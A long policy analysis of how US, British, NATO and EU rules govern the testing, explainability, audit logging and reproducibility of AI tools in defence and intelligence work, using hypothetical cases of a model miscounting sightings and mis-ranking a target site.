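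The memorandum also changed what "responsible AI" means. The department's 2022 strategy used the term for designing, deploying and using AI in ways that put the department's ethical principles into practice and make systems more trustworthy. GAO reports that under the 2026 strategy, the term means using models free from usage policies that may limit lawful military applications. The 2026 strategy also makes a model's "objectivity" a primary procurement criterion.

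The new definition covers what a vendor may forbid instead of what the department itself must check. There is a serious argument for the change, because a vendor whose policy makes a model refuse a lawful request during an operation has in effect overruled a commander. The concern is a practical one, since the department had a contract dispute with one such vendor, Anthropic. But removing usage restrictions does not make a model accurate, and an unrestricted model can still report two sightings where there was one.

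The two definitions now coexist. In October, GAO still described responsible AI in terms of the ethical principles. Section 1533 also requires the assessment framework to include compliance with such principles, and a memorandum from the Secretary cannot remove that requirement.

### Speed against prior assessment

In a speech at SpaceX in January, Hegseth called staffing and committee cycles of months and years unacceptable, and argued that moving too slowly was a bigger risk to national security than "imperfect alignment". In Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the CDAO, saw the office's transfer to the under secretary for research and engineering as an opportunity "to move much more quickly", though some analysts had feared that the office would lose influence.

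Defenders of speed could also make more of the safety argument for it. A slow process keeps known faults in use and delays the discovery of new ones. Analysts who use a tool every day will find errors that no tester thought of, but only after the department deploys it.

That last argument only works if somebody records the errors. An analyst who believes the port summary has no reason to report it. A fault in a new version could reach hundreds of thousands of users within days, and a later correction cannot undo some of its effects, such as a strike on the wrong warehouse. Owen Daniels of CSET at Georgetown University rejects the supposed trade-off altogether. He told Military Times, in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI". On this view, testing shows operators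 where a system is weak, so they can use the rest of it with more confidence. GAO similarly argues that responsible practice helps warfighters adopt AI quickly.

Daniels is right about most faults, but a thorough assessment takes time that a unit in combat may not have. How much time depends on whether the tests already exist. If intelligence staff had already written 300 test cases containing repeated reports and marked the correct count for each, running them on a new version would probably take a machine a few hours, well within 30 days. Writing those cases on a classified network with experienced analysts could take months. A department that wrote its test sets early could therefore update quickly and still check each version for known faults. Without them, it would have to delay the update or deploy it untested.

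Unknown faults are harder to address, and the two sides disagree about them. No fixed test set will catch a failure that nobody anticipated. The department could reasonably accept this risk for a tool that drafts routine letters and fix problems as users find them, but it should wait longer before using one that helps choose targets. The risk-based levels in section 1533 would allow this distinction.

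### What GAO found

GAO published its review on October 14, 2026. CDAO officials told GAO that the department had reported 378 AI use cases as of February. GAO surveyed ten officials, each from a different part of the department, about one selected use case apiece. The cases included automatic target recognition and agents, so the survey covers more than language models.

NPR reported the answers in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, published by KJZZ. The questions referred to six tenets for responsible AI that the department issued in a 2021 memorandum, including oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. Most officials said their projects had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, but four said their project's requirements were not aligned with them. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system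 after deployment. Six had identified risks in using their system in an operational environment.

The four-in-ten result is less precise than it sounds. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that these four respondents said no requirements for their case matched the tenets, which is a stronger claim than saying the requirements as a whole were not aligned. On either wording, a team might have followed the tenets without writing them into its requirements. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, also told NPR that some projects were at an early stage and that the tenets are not binding.

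Ten cases are too few to show how common these problems are. If GAO had drawn them at random, a result of four in ten would be consistent with a true share of anywhere from about 12% to 74%, at 95% confidence. The cases were not drawn at random and do not support even that estimate, because the selection may have favoured unusual projects. Officials also described their own projects, and some may have judged them more favourably than an inspector would have.

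A small sample can still show that a problem exists. At least three officials close to AI projects could not tell a congressional auditor whether monitoring would continue after deployment. Someone else in each project may have known, but that would be little help to a reviewer of the port summary, because records that nobody planned to keep are unlikely to exist when an officer asks for them. The fact that six officials had identified risks is, if anything, a good sign, because it shows that their teams had looked for them.

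GAO's findings about the oversight office do not depend on the sample. The Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February 2026, and CDAO officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest while their office was restructuring. Military Times reported that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI remained incomplete in April 2026. This is a crude measure of progress because it counts a minor document the same as a major testing programme, but nearly half is a lot to have left incomplete after four years.

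The department also has a working council where its components can discuss problems with responsible AI. It did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reported that, during the gap, four components had run into problems that joint discussion could have eased. GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on staffing. The department agreed with both but had carried out neither by October 22, a GAO representative told NPR.

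This affects section 1533 because the CDAO must lead the assessment team as well as oversee responsible AI. The team can borrow people from the services and other offices, so it could still succeed with only three posts filled. But writing performance standards takes specialists, and the division that already works on testing and monitoring has few to lend. Responsibilities were unclear even before the restructuring. At a hearing in May 2025, Representative Don Bacon complained of "too little clarity in who is responsible for what", and GAO has asked Congress to consider ordering the department to settle who is responsible.

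### Intelligence agencies and the replaced memorandum of 2024

The same act's most relevant provision for the intelligence agencies is section 6603, which covers publicly available AI models in classified environments. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary, it directs the creation of testing standards for common uses, covering "performance, efficacy, safety, fairness, transparency, accountability, appropriateness, lawfulness, and trustworthiness". Section 6603 lists transparency and accountability explicitly, whereas section 1533 leaves them to the ethical principles. But the list is so broad that the agencies could justify almost any test as serving some part of it, so its value will depend on the standards they write.

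Section 6602 requires intelligence officials to find AI systems that one agency uses and others could adopt, and to write policies and contract terms that make sharing easier. The National Security Agency must develop guidance under section 6601 on protecting AI from theft and sabotage by foreign states. Section 6604 requires guidelines for removing DeepSeek from intelligence systems.

President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, from October 2024, governed much of this field until June 2026. Its accompanying framework prohibited some uses of AI and required agencies to assess and test high-impact ones. On June 5, 2026, President Trump replaced the memorandum with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the new memorandum also rescinds the "associated guidance", which presumably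 includes the framework. An agency that still cites the 2024 framework as the source of its testing duties is therefore probably relying on rescinded guidance.

NSPM-11 has four pillars: adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Assurance requires agencies to make systems reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and to protect them from interference. Accountability includes a ban on using AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented the memorandum as a way to give the military and intelligence agencies the most advanced and reliable systems while ensuring responsible use.

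Critics doubt the second half of that claim. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, argued in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the text only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* is more measured, and notes that the memorandum revoked certain Biden-era restrictions while speeding up adoption. For auditing, the more practical worry is that words such as "steerable" need a test. An official who must show that a model is steerable has to decide which instructions to try, how often the model may fail to follow them and who checks the results.

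The statute also matters because a president can replace a predecessor's memorandum, as the succession of memoranda shows, but only Congress can repeal section 1533.

### Civilian agencies, and bills for 2027

Civilian agencies follow two memoranda that the White House Office of Management and Budget issued on April 3, 2025: M-25-21, on using AI, and M-25-22, on buying it. M-25-21 requires agencies to test high-impact AI before deployment and to monitor it afterwards. Neither memorandum applies to AI that forms part of a national security system. GAO has reported that the Defense Department is also exempt from submitting an inventory of its AI uses, so the public has no list of the 378 cases. As a result, the duty to test before deployment can be clearer for a civilian tool that helps decide who receives a benefit than for the tool that wrote the port summary.

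Congress is considering further rules for defence. A bipartisan Senate bill would direct the Secretary to create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). Compulsory reports could be very useful if they covered faults that a vendor finds after delivery, since an agency on an isolated network may have no other way to learn of them. Three Democratic senators, Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons, had written in September that they were concerned agencies were putting rapid adoption ahead of governance. Proposals for fiscal year 2027 also address AI incident reporting and the rapid deployment of new models, but it is unclear whether either will become law.

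## What the rules mean by traceable, explainable and understandable

The assessment framework that Congress ordered has to include compliance with the Defense Department's ethical principles for AI, and one of those principles is that AI should be "traceable". British defence policy has a principle called "understanding", and NATO has one called "explainability and traceability". A vendor and an auditor could both accept these words and still expect very different evidence, because the words could refer to any of the following:

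- Build records, which are documents on how the developer made the model, such as the sources of its training data, its version number and its test results.
- Reasons for an output, meaning an account of which inputs led to a particular answer.
- An account of the internal computation, meaning what the weights and activations did between the prompt and the answer. Producing one takes white-box access.

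A developer with excellent records of how a model was built may still be unable to explain any of its answers. Users can often find good reasons for an answer in the source documents, even if they have not seen the model's weights.

### The American wording

The US Department of Defense adopted its ethical principles for AI on February 21, 2020, and reaffirmed them in a 2021 memorandum, *Implementing Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Department of Defense*. The traceability principle requires "relevant personnel" to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, how developers built it and how it operates. It also calls for transparent and auditable methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation. Nearly all of this concerns records of how a system was built. The principle does not mention individual outputs, so the department could arguably comply without knowing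 why a model ranked one warehouse above another.

The principles are still in force, although the Defense Secretary redefined "responsible AI" in January 2026. More recent guidance also bases traceability on records. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that the Accelerated Mission Software guidance, which took effect on September 8, 2026, requires programmers who use AI to record the models, versions and significant datasets that generate or test their code. One stated purpose is "traceability of AI-driven components".

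The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), goes somewhat further. It requires appropriate technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". Scharre (2023), of the think tank Center for a New American Security, noted that this clause was new. He connected it with deep learning, which underlies today's large models and often produces systems that are hard to explain.

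The phrase "explainable by" means that somebody in the programme must be able to explain the technology. An engineer who can describe in general how a language model turns a prompt into text might satisfy this requirement. A stricter reading could require an explanation of each engagement, and the directive does not specify which is needed. It does instruct two senior officials to work out "concrete, testable requirements" for applying the ethical principles, which suggests that its drafters did not think the principles were testable as they stood. The directive is more specific about controls, which must let trained operators easily see which actions they need to take and which the system will take.

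The directive applies only to weapon systems, so it probably does not cover a tool that ranks sites for an analyst, even if a strike follows from the ranking. The 2023 wording may also be out of date. In NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of June 2026, the White House ordered an update within 90 days (by September 3), but it is unclear whether the department issued one.

NSPM-11 itself does not require AI to be explainable or traceable. It comes closest to a requirement about the inside of a model when it defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's "internal behavior" towards given objectives. But a developer can shape a model's behaviour through further training without being able to explain how the new behaviour works.

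### The British and NATO wording

The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) gives the fullest treatment. Its principle of understanding requires the relevant people to appropriately understand AI systems "and their outputs", so it covers individual answers, which the American principle does not mention. All these texts rely heavily on the word "appropriate", but JSP 936 has a procedure for deciding what it means. Project teams must identify everyone who deals with the system and work out how much each group needs to understand.

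The policy also states that models should have "context appropriate interpretability", which it describes as transparency, explanations of outputs and measures of uncertainty that users can understand. This meaning is looser than the one researchers use, so a supplier could follow this part of the policy without examining the model's internals. This part also uses "should", while the stricter parts use "must".

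The ministry accepts that explaining an individual decision in terms people understand can be "difficult or impossible", even for designers who know how the system learned. It holds that what matters is how well the system performs, so testing is critically important.

JSP 936 comes closest to addressing the inside of a model where it suggests that test evidence should include "internal algorithm/model structural coverage". In ordinary software, structural coverage is the share of the code that the tests have run. For a neural network, it might mean the share of units activated during testing. A high figure would show that the tests had activated most of the units, but not what those units do.

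JSP 936 also uses traceability in a separate sense, taken from software engineering. Engineers trace each requirement down to the code that fulfils it, and each piece of code back up to a requirement. With machine learning, they often can't do this at the lowest level. The ministry instead requires evidence that the training algorithm and the data requirements, taken together, meet the intent of the requirement. Build records are therefore more important as evidence than they would be for ordinary software.

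JSP 936 appears to be in force. In a report that followed the 2025 Strategic Defence Review, the UK Ministry of Defence called Part 1 its "principal policy framework" for adopting AI safely and responsibly. Part 2, a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, was not public in July 2025, so outsiders could not see how project teams were supposed to apply the principles. The policy's wording could also change, because the ministry's leaders promised in a 2026 open letter, *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence*, to develop a legal and ethical framework for AI.

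NATO's principles date from October 2021 and were revised in July 2024, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. Under the principle of explainability and traceability, AI applications will be "appropriately understandable and transparent", including through review methods, sources and procedures. Checks can take place at NATO or national level. The principle mostly calls for records of how a system was built and a way to review them, and each ally can decide how much explanation of outputs to add. According to JSP 936, NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board was developing a certification standard for responsible AI, which could make the principle more precise.

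None of these texts clearly requires an explanation of a model's internal computation. A strict reading of "explainable" in the American directive could require one, but probably no developer could provide it for a large language model today.

### One wrong ranking

Suppose an analyst gives a model reports on 30 buildings and asks which are most likely to hold missile parts. A drone can look at three before dark. The model ranks a fish-processing plant first, citing lorries at night and a new fence. The plant turns out to be empty, and the parts are in a garage the model ranked eleventh. Suppose also that the plant has the same name as a known weapons depot in another province, and that the model ranked it first because of the name.

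| | Analyst, before the flight | Commander | Later inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build records | Whether anyone tested the model at ranking sites | How often it was wrong in tests, and in what conditions | Which version ran, and whether the tests included misleading names |
| Reasons for the output | Which reports to open and check | Whether the evidence justifies using the drone | Whether the reports supported the ranking |
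| Account of the internal computation | Probably nothing in time to be useful | Whether the tool is likely to make the same error elsewhere | That the name raised the ranking, and perhaps how |

The analyst opens the two reports and confirms that there were lorries and a new fence. The explanation describes the documents accurately but leaves out the name, so nothing in it gives the analyst grounds to object. The reasons a model states may not be the ones that determined its answer.

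The inquiry could get further without looking inside the model. It could remove one report at a time and run the ranking again. If the tool gives each site a score, the effect of report i is

Δᵢ = s(D) − s(D without i)

where D is the full set of reports and s is the plant's average score over repeated runs. A large Δᵢ means that the report mattered. This method can mislead when one report copies another, because removing either alone may change very little even if the pair together decided the ranking. It also would not find the fault here if the name appeared in every report. An investigator who thought to change the name could run the original reports with a neutral one, see the plant fall to twentieth and have strong evidence of the cause. All of this depends on the agency having kept the same version of the model. White-box access would be more useful for causes that nobody thinks to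 test.

Even a correct explanation of this error would not tell the commander whether to trust tomorrow's ranking. Ward's *Interpretability requirements*, written for the Assuring Autonomy International Programme at the University of York, distinguishes two reasons for wanting interpretability. A project may have to explain an accident after it occurs, perhaps for legal reasons, or it may be unable to tolerate any accident and so need enough transparency to predict what the model will do. Ward says users and accident investigators mostly need explanations of single decisions, while developers mostly need to understand the model's overall logic.

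The inquiry's finding about the name explains what happened in the past, but it doesn't show how often misleading names affect rankings. They might affect one ranking in ten or one in ten thousand, and testers could find out by running many sets of reports with the names switched. Conversely, a tool's 90% success rate in realistic tests gives the commander a useful forecast without explaining any of the tool's results.

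Some of the most practical safeguards in JSP 936 don't require explaining the model. Anyone who uses AI to produce a document must disclose this, so the commander would know where the ranking came from. When AI advises an operator, the project team should identify other sources of information. For important or risky decisions, a subject matter expert should do additional checks on the output. An expert who knew the province might have noticed the coincidence of names.

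### Evidence from suppliers

For a commercial model, the vendor holds most of the build records. JSP 936 requires as much confidence in AI the ministry buys as in AI it builds, and notes that project teams may need extra assurance when a supplier's evidence falls short. When drawing up contracts, teams should consider access to data and algorithms as well as to the finished model. Security, privacy or intellectual property can justify withholding some of this, but the team should then find another way to understand the system sufficiently.

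In NSPM-11, the White House told American agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can materially modify an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. If agencies enforce this, an inquiry should at least be able to establish which version of the model ranked the fish-processing plant, even when the vendor hosts it.

The most detailed British proposal on suppliers comes from the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute. Powell and Oswald (2024), in *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security*, interviewed 28 people from government, industry and academia and held a workshop with 11 industry representatives. They define assurance as the processes for evaluating and communicating, throughout a system's life, whether it:

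- does everything it is supposed to do, and nothing it shouldn't
- complies with the values of the organisation that deploys it
- suits the particular use

The proposal centres on a system card, a standard document with sections on the mission and legal compliance, the supply chain, performance and security, and ethics. Ideally the supplier and the agency complete it together. The completed card becomes the assurance case, the main body of evidence that the system meets its requirements. An agency that has no relationship with the supplier has to gather the evidence itself.

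A card's usefulness depends on the information in it and the people who review it, so Powell and Oswald add three supporting measures. Agencies would have guidance on what counts as strong evidence, including a list of approved tests and standards. They would train staff to review the cards, and they would write contract clauses that require suppliers to disclose more. The clauses may be the hardest part, because concerns about copyright and intellectual property already stop suppliers from being fully open about their data.

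A good card for the site-ranking tool would have shown whether anyone had tested it on buildings with misleading names, but it would not have explained the ranking. Powell and Oswald did not examine particular technologies in depth, and they recommended that agencies write example assurance cases, including one for language models in intelligence analysis.

It is unclear whether any British agency has adopted the card or written such a case. JSP 936 appeared ten months later and also covers suppliers' evidence and the origins of data, but this overlap does not show that the proposal influenced it. Powell and Oswald also recommended that government centres of AI expertise, such as the AI Safety Institute, help the security departments with assurance. In June 2026 the UK Ministry of Defence committed to working with the institute, by then renamed the AI Security Institute, to "explore" ways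 to "rapidly evaluate any model, from any supplier for any task".

That plan depends more on government testing than on suppliers' documents, so a vendor cannot rely on a flattering model card. But testers would still have to learn about the training data from the vendor, and a promise to explore something is a weak commitment.

### What the EU's AI Act leaves out

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, does not apply to AI systems placed on the market or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on the purpose, not the user, so it can cover a private contractor as well as an army. The purpose must be exclusive, so if a defence ministry lent its site-ranking tool to the police for ordinary investigations, the Act would apply to that use.

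The duties most relevant to police and other public bodies concern "high-risk" systems. These include certain tools for judging the reliability of evidence or the risk that a person will offend, and tools for deciding claims for asylum and public benefits. Once the high-risk rules apply, these systems must record events automatically, and the bodies that use them must generally keep any logs they control for at least six months. Developers must make the systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output, and supply instructions that cover accuracy and known limitations. With some exceptions, people significantly affected by a resulting decision can obtain an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

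The Act requires records of how a system was built and some reasons for its outputs, but no account of its internal computation. It may not require much of a police force that uses a system to rank warehouses, because the law enforcement uses it lists as high-risk mostly concern people and evidence.

The Act can still help a defence ministry indirectly, because it requires developers of general-purpose models on the European market to write technical documentation, with exceptions for some open-source models. A ministry that buys such a model could ask for this documentation.

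### Whether explanations should be compulsory

There are good reasons to make explanations compulsory where mistakes can kill people. A commander who orders a strike has to answer for it, and it is hard to see how anyone could exercise judgement over a ranking that nobody can question. An explanation gives the analyst a chance to object before the drone leaves, and gives a court or an injured person something to contest afterwards. Test results are not a substitute, because a tool that is right 90% of the time may be wrong today, and the analyst cannot tell from the percentage whether it is.

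The counterargument is that explanations matter less than tested reliability. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) argues that "meaningful" human control has no measurable criteria, and that any oversight system needs "rigorous behavioral validation". It also criticises Directive 3000.09 and Britain's 2024 guidance for not specifying how their principles apply to modern, adaptive weapon systems.

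Requiring explanations could also reduce accuracy if it ruled out the best models. Suppose a simple model that analysts can follow step by step puts the right site in its top three 70 times out of 100, and an opaque one does so 90 times. To match the opaque model, analysts would have to use the simple model's explanations to correct 20 of its 30 errors without spoiling any of its correct rankings.

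Experiments give some reason to doubt that explanations would help people catch an AI's mistakes. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people judge reviews and answer law school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct, and participants did no better with explanations than when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with help from a statistical model. Participants who could see how the model worked were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

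Some results are positive. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues gave participants mazes to solve with a simulated AI, and found that explanations reduced overreliance when they made a difficult answer much easier to check. Participants in all three studies were doing ordinary tasks with little at stake, so trained analysts might do better, or worse under time pressure. The studies suggest that the effort needed to check an explanation matters more than whether there is one.

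Test results apply only to conditions like those of the test. If the adversary starts hiding parts in garages, last year's score may be worthless, and an analyst who reads the system's reasons might notice the change before anyone has written a new test. JSP 936 addresses part of this problem by requiring teams to define the conditions in which a system works acceptably and to monitor whether it is still operating within them.

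A rule that requires only an explanation would therefore probably do little for accuracy, and could make analysts too trusting. A better rule would require tests as well as reasons that the analyst can check in the time available, such as a link from each claim to the passage that supports it. When there is no time to check, as when a ship has seconds to stop a missile, the commander has to rely on the tests.

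## Audit logs: what is recorded and what can be reconstructed

An inquiry into a wrong ranking or a false summary depends on records that someone chose to keep beforehand. An audit log is a protected, time-ordered record of who did what on a system. The US rules for such logs are detailed, but they were written mostly for logins, files and network connections. An agency could follow them and still have no record of what an analyst asked a model or what the model answered.

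### What the logging rules cover

The basic requirements for logs are controls in NIST Special Publication 800-53, the catalogue that the Risk Management Framework draws on. Most of them are in the audit family (prefix AU). A related control, SI-4 on system monitoring, belongs to a different family.

| Control | What the agency must do |
|---|---|
| AU-2 | Choose which events to log |
| AU-3 | Record what happened, when, where, from what source, with what outcome, and who or what was involved |
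| AU-6 | Review the records for unusual activity and report findings |
| AU-9 | Protect the log from unauthorised access, alteration and deletion |
| AU-10 | Keep evidence that stops a person or program from credibly denying an action |
| AU-11 | Keep records for a period that the agency sets |
| AU-14 | Be able to record the content of a user's session |
| SI-4 | Monitor the system for attacks and unauthorised use |

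NIST published the current, fifth revision of the catalogue in 2020 and amended it in August 2025. The Defense Department requires its organisations to use controls from that revision.

DoD's guide to authorising AI systems names AU-6 and SI-4 as key protections while a team trains a model, but only SI-4 once the model is in use. Its table of suggested priorities for development includes most of the audit family, while the table for deployment includes none of it, although it does suggest logging the use of administrator powers. Neither table lists AU-11, which covers retention. The tables are only suggestions, and every system still has its baseline of controls. But a team that used them as a checklist would put most of its logging effort into training, which for a commercial model happens at the vendor, and little into recording the analyst's requests.

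Retention periods for civilian agencies used to come from M-21-31, a memorandum OMB issued in August 2021. It had three tiers of logging, according to *OMB M-21-31 Logging Compliance*, a page from the government hosting service Cloud.gov. Agencies had to keep logs for 12 months in active storage and another 18 in cold storage, which is cheaper but slower to search, according to *From M-21-31 to M-26-14* by the software vendor Elastic.

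*Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026) rescinded M-21-31 on May 22, 2026, on the grounds that keeping vast quantities of logs without clear use was neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. Under the replacement, M-26-14, logs must be searchable for at least six months and retrievable for a year. The memorandum is not quite consistent, because its logging maturity scale requires only three months of searchable logs at level 3, which agencies must reach by about the middle of 2027.

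M-26-14 also exempts national security systems and the Defense Department and intelligence systems whose compromise would do the most damage to their missions. DoD's guide still cites M-21-31, which has been rescinded, as part of the basis for monitoring AI systems. How long a Secret network keeps its logs therefore depends on the department's own policies and on the period its organisations set under AU-11.

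For language models, the content of logs is a bigger problem than how long they are kept. The minimum list in M-26-14 covers the identity behind each operation, network addresses, the data that someone opened or changed, and changes in privileges. It does not mention prompts or model outputs. The memorandum discusses AI as a tool for attackers and for analysing logs, but it sets no logging requirements specific to AI systems. In the port summary case, records that met the list would show that the analyst logged in, that the tool opened forty files and that a server sent something back. They would not have to include the question or the summary. A session recording under AU-14 could capture both, but the guide suggests AU-14 only for the hosts on which teams develop models.

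Commercial software can already record more than the rules require. Microsoft's *Enable Diagnostic Logging for AI Services and Agents* describes settings that capture prompts, completions, token counts, content filter results and the plug-ins an agent calls. An administrator has to turn these settings on. Microsoft recommends keeping the logs ready for analysis for 90 to 180 days, but 90 days would be shorter than the six months that civilian agencies now need.

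### One request, field by field

Answering the reviewer's questions about the port summary would require a record with roughly these fields. The entries in the middle column are invented.

| Field | Port summary | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| User and clearance | The analyst's account, cleared to Secret | Whether this person was entitled to see the sources |
| Model version and weight hash | Version name, plus a fingerprint of the weights file | Which model to test again |
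| System prompt | The platform's standing instructions, including "keep to one page" | Whether the platform contributed to the error |
| Retrieved documents | The text of the reports as the model received them | Whether both reports of the sighting went in |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.7 and a random seed | Whether a second run could match the first |
| Output | The full summary before anyone edited it | Which words the model wrote |
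| Tool calls | A database search, with its terms and results | How the system found the reports |
| Human decision | Sent on unchanged after 40 seconds | How much checking the analyst did |

The log has to record the clearance the analyst held at the time of the request. If it only points to a personnel database, a reviewer who looks it up a year later will find the analyst's current clearance, which may be different.

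The version name is weak evidence by itself, because a vendor can replace a model and keep the name. A hash of the model's weights is better evidence. A hash function turns a file into a short string of fixed length, and changing even one bit of the file produces a different string. If the server computes and logs the hash when it loads the weights, a reviewer can check months later whether an archived file is the same one. The record should also identify the software that ran the model, since the same weights can give slightly different results in different software. An agency that rents a closed model usually has to rely on the vendor for this information.

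A log that keeps the final prompt exactly as the model received it shows which text from the retrieved documents the model had when it wrote a summary. A list of file names takes less space, but somebody may correct or withdraw a report after the summary goes out. The list also doesn't show whether the software shortened the reports to fit the model's input limit. If the software cut a paragraph in which the author of one report acknowledged copying another, and the summary then treated the two as independent sources, the fault lies with the software. The saved prompt would show that the paragraph was missing.

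The log should record both the request and the result of each tool call, because the same database search will probably return something different next month. Many current models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. It makes sense to keep that text too, although it may not reflect what determined the answer.

The human decision is probably the field most often missing, because it happens in another system. The analyst copies the summary into an email or a briefing, and the model's log ends there. Giving each output a reference number that is copied along with the text would let a reviewer connect the decision to the logged output. Recording how long the analyst took would also be useful. A commander who saw that a summary of forty reports had been sent on after 40 seconds would know that nobody had checked it against them.

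### Making alteration detectable

Suppose an official who would be embarrassed by the port summary has administrator access to the log, and changes the stored output so that it mentions one sighting. A hash chain can expose the change. Each record is stored with a hash that covers both the record and the previous hash:

hᵢ = H(rᵢ ‖ hᵢ₋₁)

where rᵢ is record number i, ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end, and H is the hash function. If the official edits record 500, its contents no longer match h₅₀₀. Replacing h₅₀₀ with a correct value makes h₅₀₁ wrong, and so on to the end of the log.

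The official could quickly recompute every later hash, so the agency has to copy the latest hash at intervals to a place that the log's administrators cannot change, such as another office's system. If it does this every hour, the official has at most an hour to alter a record without leaving evidence. The copies also show whether someone has deleted records from the end of the log, which the chain alone would not show.

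The rules mention hashing but do not require a hash chain. DoD's development priorities include AU-9(3), on cryptographic protection of audit information, and at level 3 Vought calls for logs to be "regularly hashed for veracity". An agency could meet that wording by hashing each day's file and storing the hash beside it, but someone could then replace both without being detected.

A chain protects a record only after the system has written it. It cannot show that an entry was false from the start, or that the system never logged a request. Comparing the log with an independent one helps detect both problems. For example, if the document database recorded that the model opened 40 documents and the model's log lists only 38, the log is missing two.

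The agency may also have to delete a record that contains material too highly classified for the network, and deleting it would break the chain. Engineers can avoid this by chaining a hash of each record's text and storing the text separately. They can then delete the text and keep the hash, so the chain still checks out and a reviewer can see that a record once existed.

### Why logs hold text and leave out the internals

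Storage is a minor constraint for text. If 10,000 users each make 20 requests a day, and each request involves 4,000 tokens of input and output:

10,000 × 20 × 4,000 = 800 million tokens a day

At about 4 bytes a token, that is 3.2 GB a day, or 1.2 TB a year, which fits on one ordinary disk. Long documents would raise the figure, but even if every request were 40,000 tokens long, the length of forty 1,000-token reports, the total would be about 32 GB a day.

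The model's activations are a different matter. Take a model with 80 layers whose internal vectors hold 8,192 numbers each, which are the dimensions of the 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3. Saving one vector per layer at 2 bytes a number takes:

80 × 8,192 × 2 ≈ 1.3 million bytes per token

For 800 million tokens, this comes to about 1.05 petabytes (PB) a day, which is over 300,000 times the size of the text. Storing a year of this data would take more than 380 PB. Even this leaves out many of the intermediate values the model computes inside each layer.

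Routine logs hold text, so a reviewer who wants the model's activations has to recompute them. The reviewer can do this without regenerating the output, by feeding in the recorded prompt followed by the recorded output. The model then computes activations for every token of both in a single pass. The values may differ from the originals in the last digits, but they should be close enough for most kinds of analysis. Storing token IDs as well as text helps, because the same sentence can sometimes be split into tokens in more than one way.

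All of this requires the weights. A host that expects to lose them, for instance because the vendor is about to retire a version, could save activations for selected requests. The activations for a 4,000-token request take up about 5 GB, so saving them for 100 flagged requests a day would take about half a terabyte of storage daily.

### Running the request again

Replay means running the recorded input through the same model to see whether it gives the same output. In principle it should, because the arithmetic has no random element until the last step. There the program converts a score zᵢ for each possible next token into a probability:

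pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature. A high value spreads the probability over more tokens, and a value near zero puts nearly all of it on the highest-scoring token. The program then uses a random number to pick a token. The replay can make the same picks if the log holds the temperature, any other sampling settings and the seed for the random numbers. At a temperature of zero, programs by convention pick the highest-scoring token.

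In practice the output can differ even then, because computers round the result of each addition and the order of additions affects the rounding. In the usual 64-bit arithmetic, (1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 1 is lost in rounding, while 1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 1. Rounding errors in a language model are far smaller and normally don't change the output. But when two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny error can change which one ranks higher. The program might then write "two" instead of "a", and all the text that follows depends on that word.

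The order of additions changes mainly because servers process several people's requests in one batch to use the hardware efficiently. The software divides its sums differently for large and small batches, so an analyst's summary can depend slightly on how busy the server was, which logs do not usually record. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the company Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to a large open model 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different answers. After they rewrote the key operations so that batch size no longer affected the order of additions, all 1,000 answers were identical.

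Making outputs repeatable slows the system down. In one speed test on a smaller model, standard software took 26 seconds to process a set of requests and the best deterministic version took 42, about 60% longer. On an isolated network with a fixed number of processors, that could noticeably reduce the number of requests handled in a busy hour, though later software may have narrowed the gap. The agency would also have to keep the old software and a compatible machine, since a different type of processor can also change the rounding.

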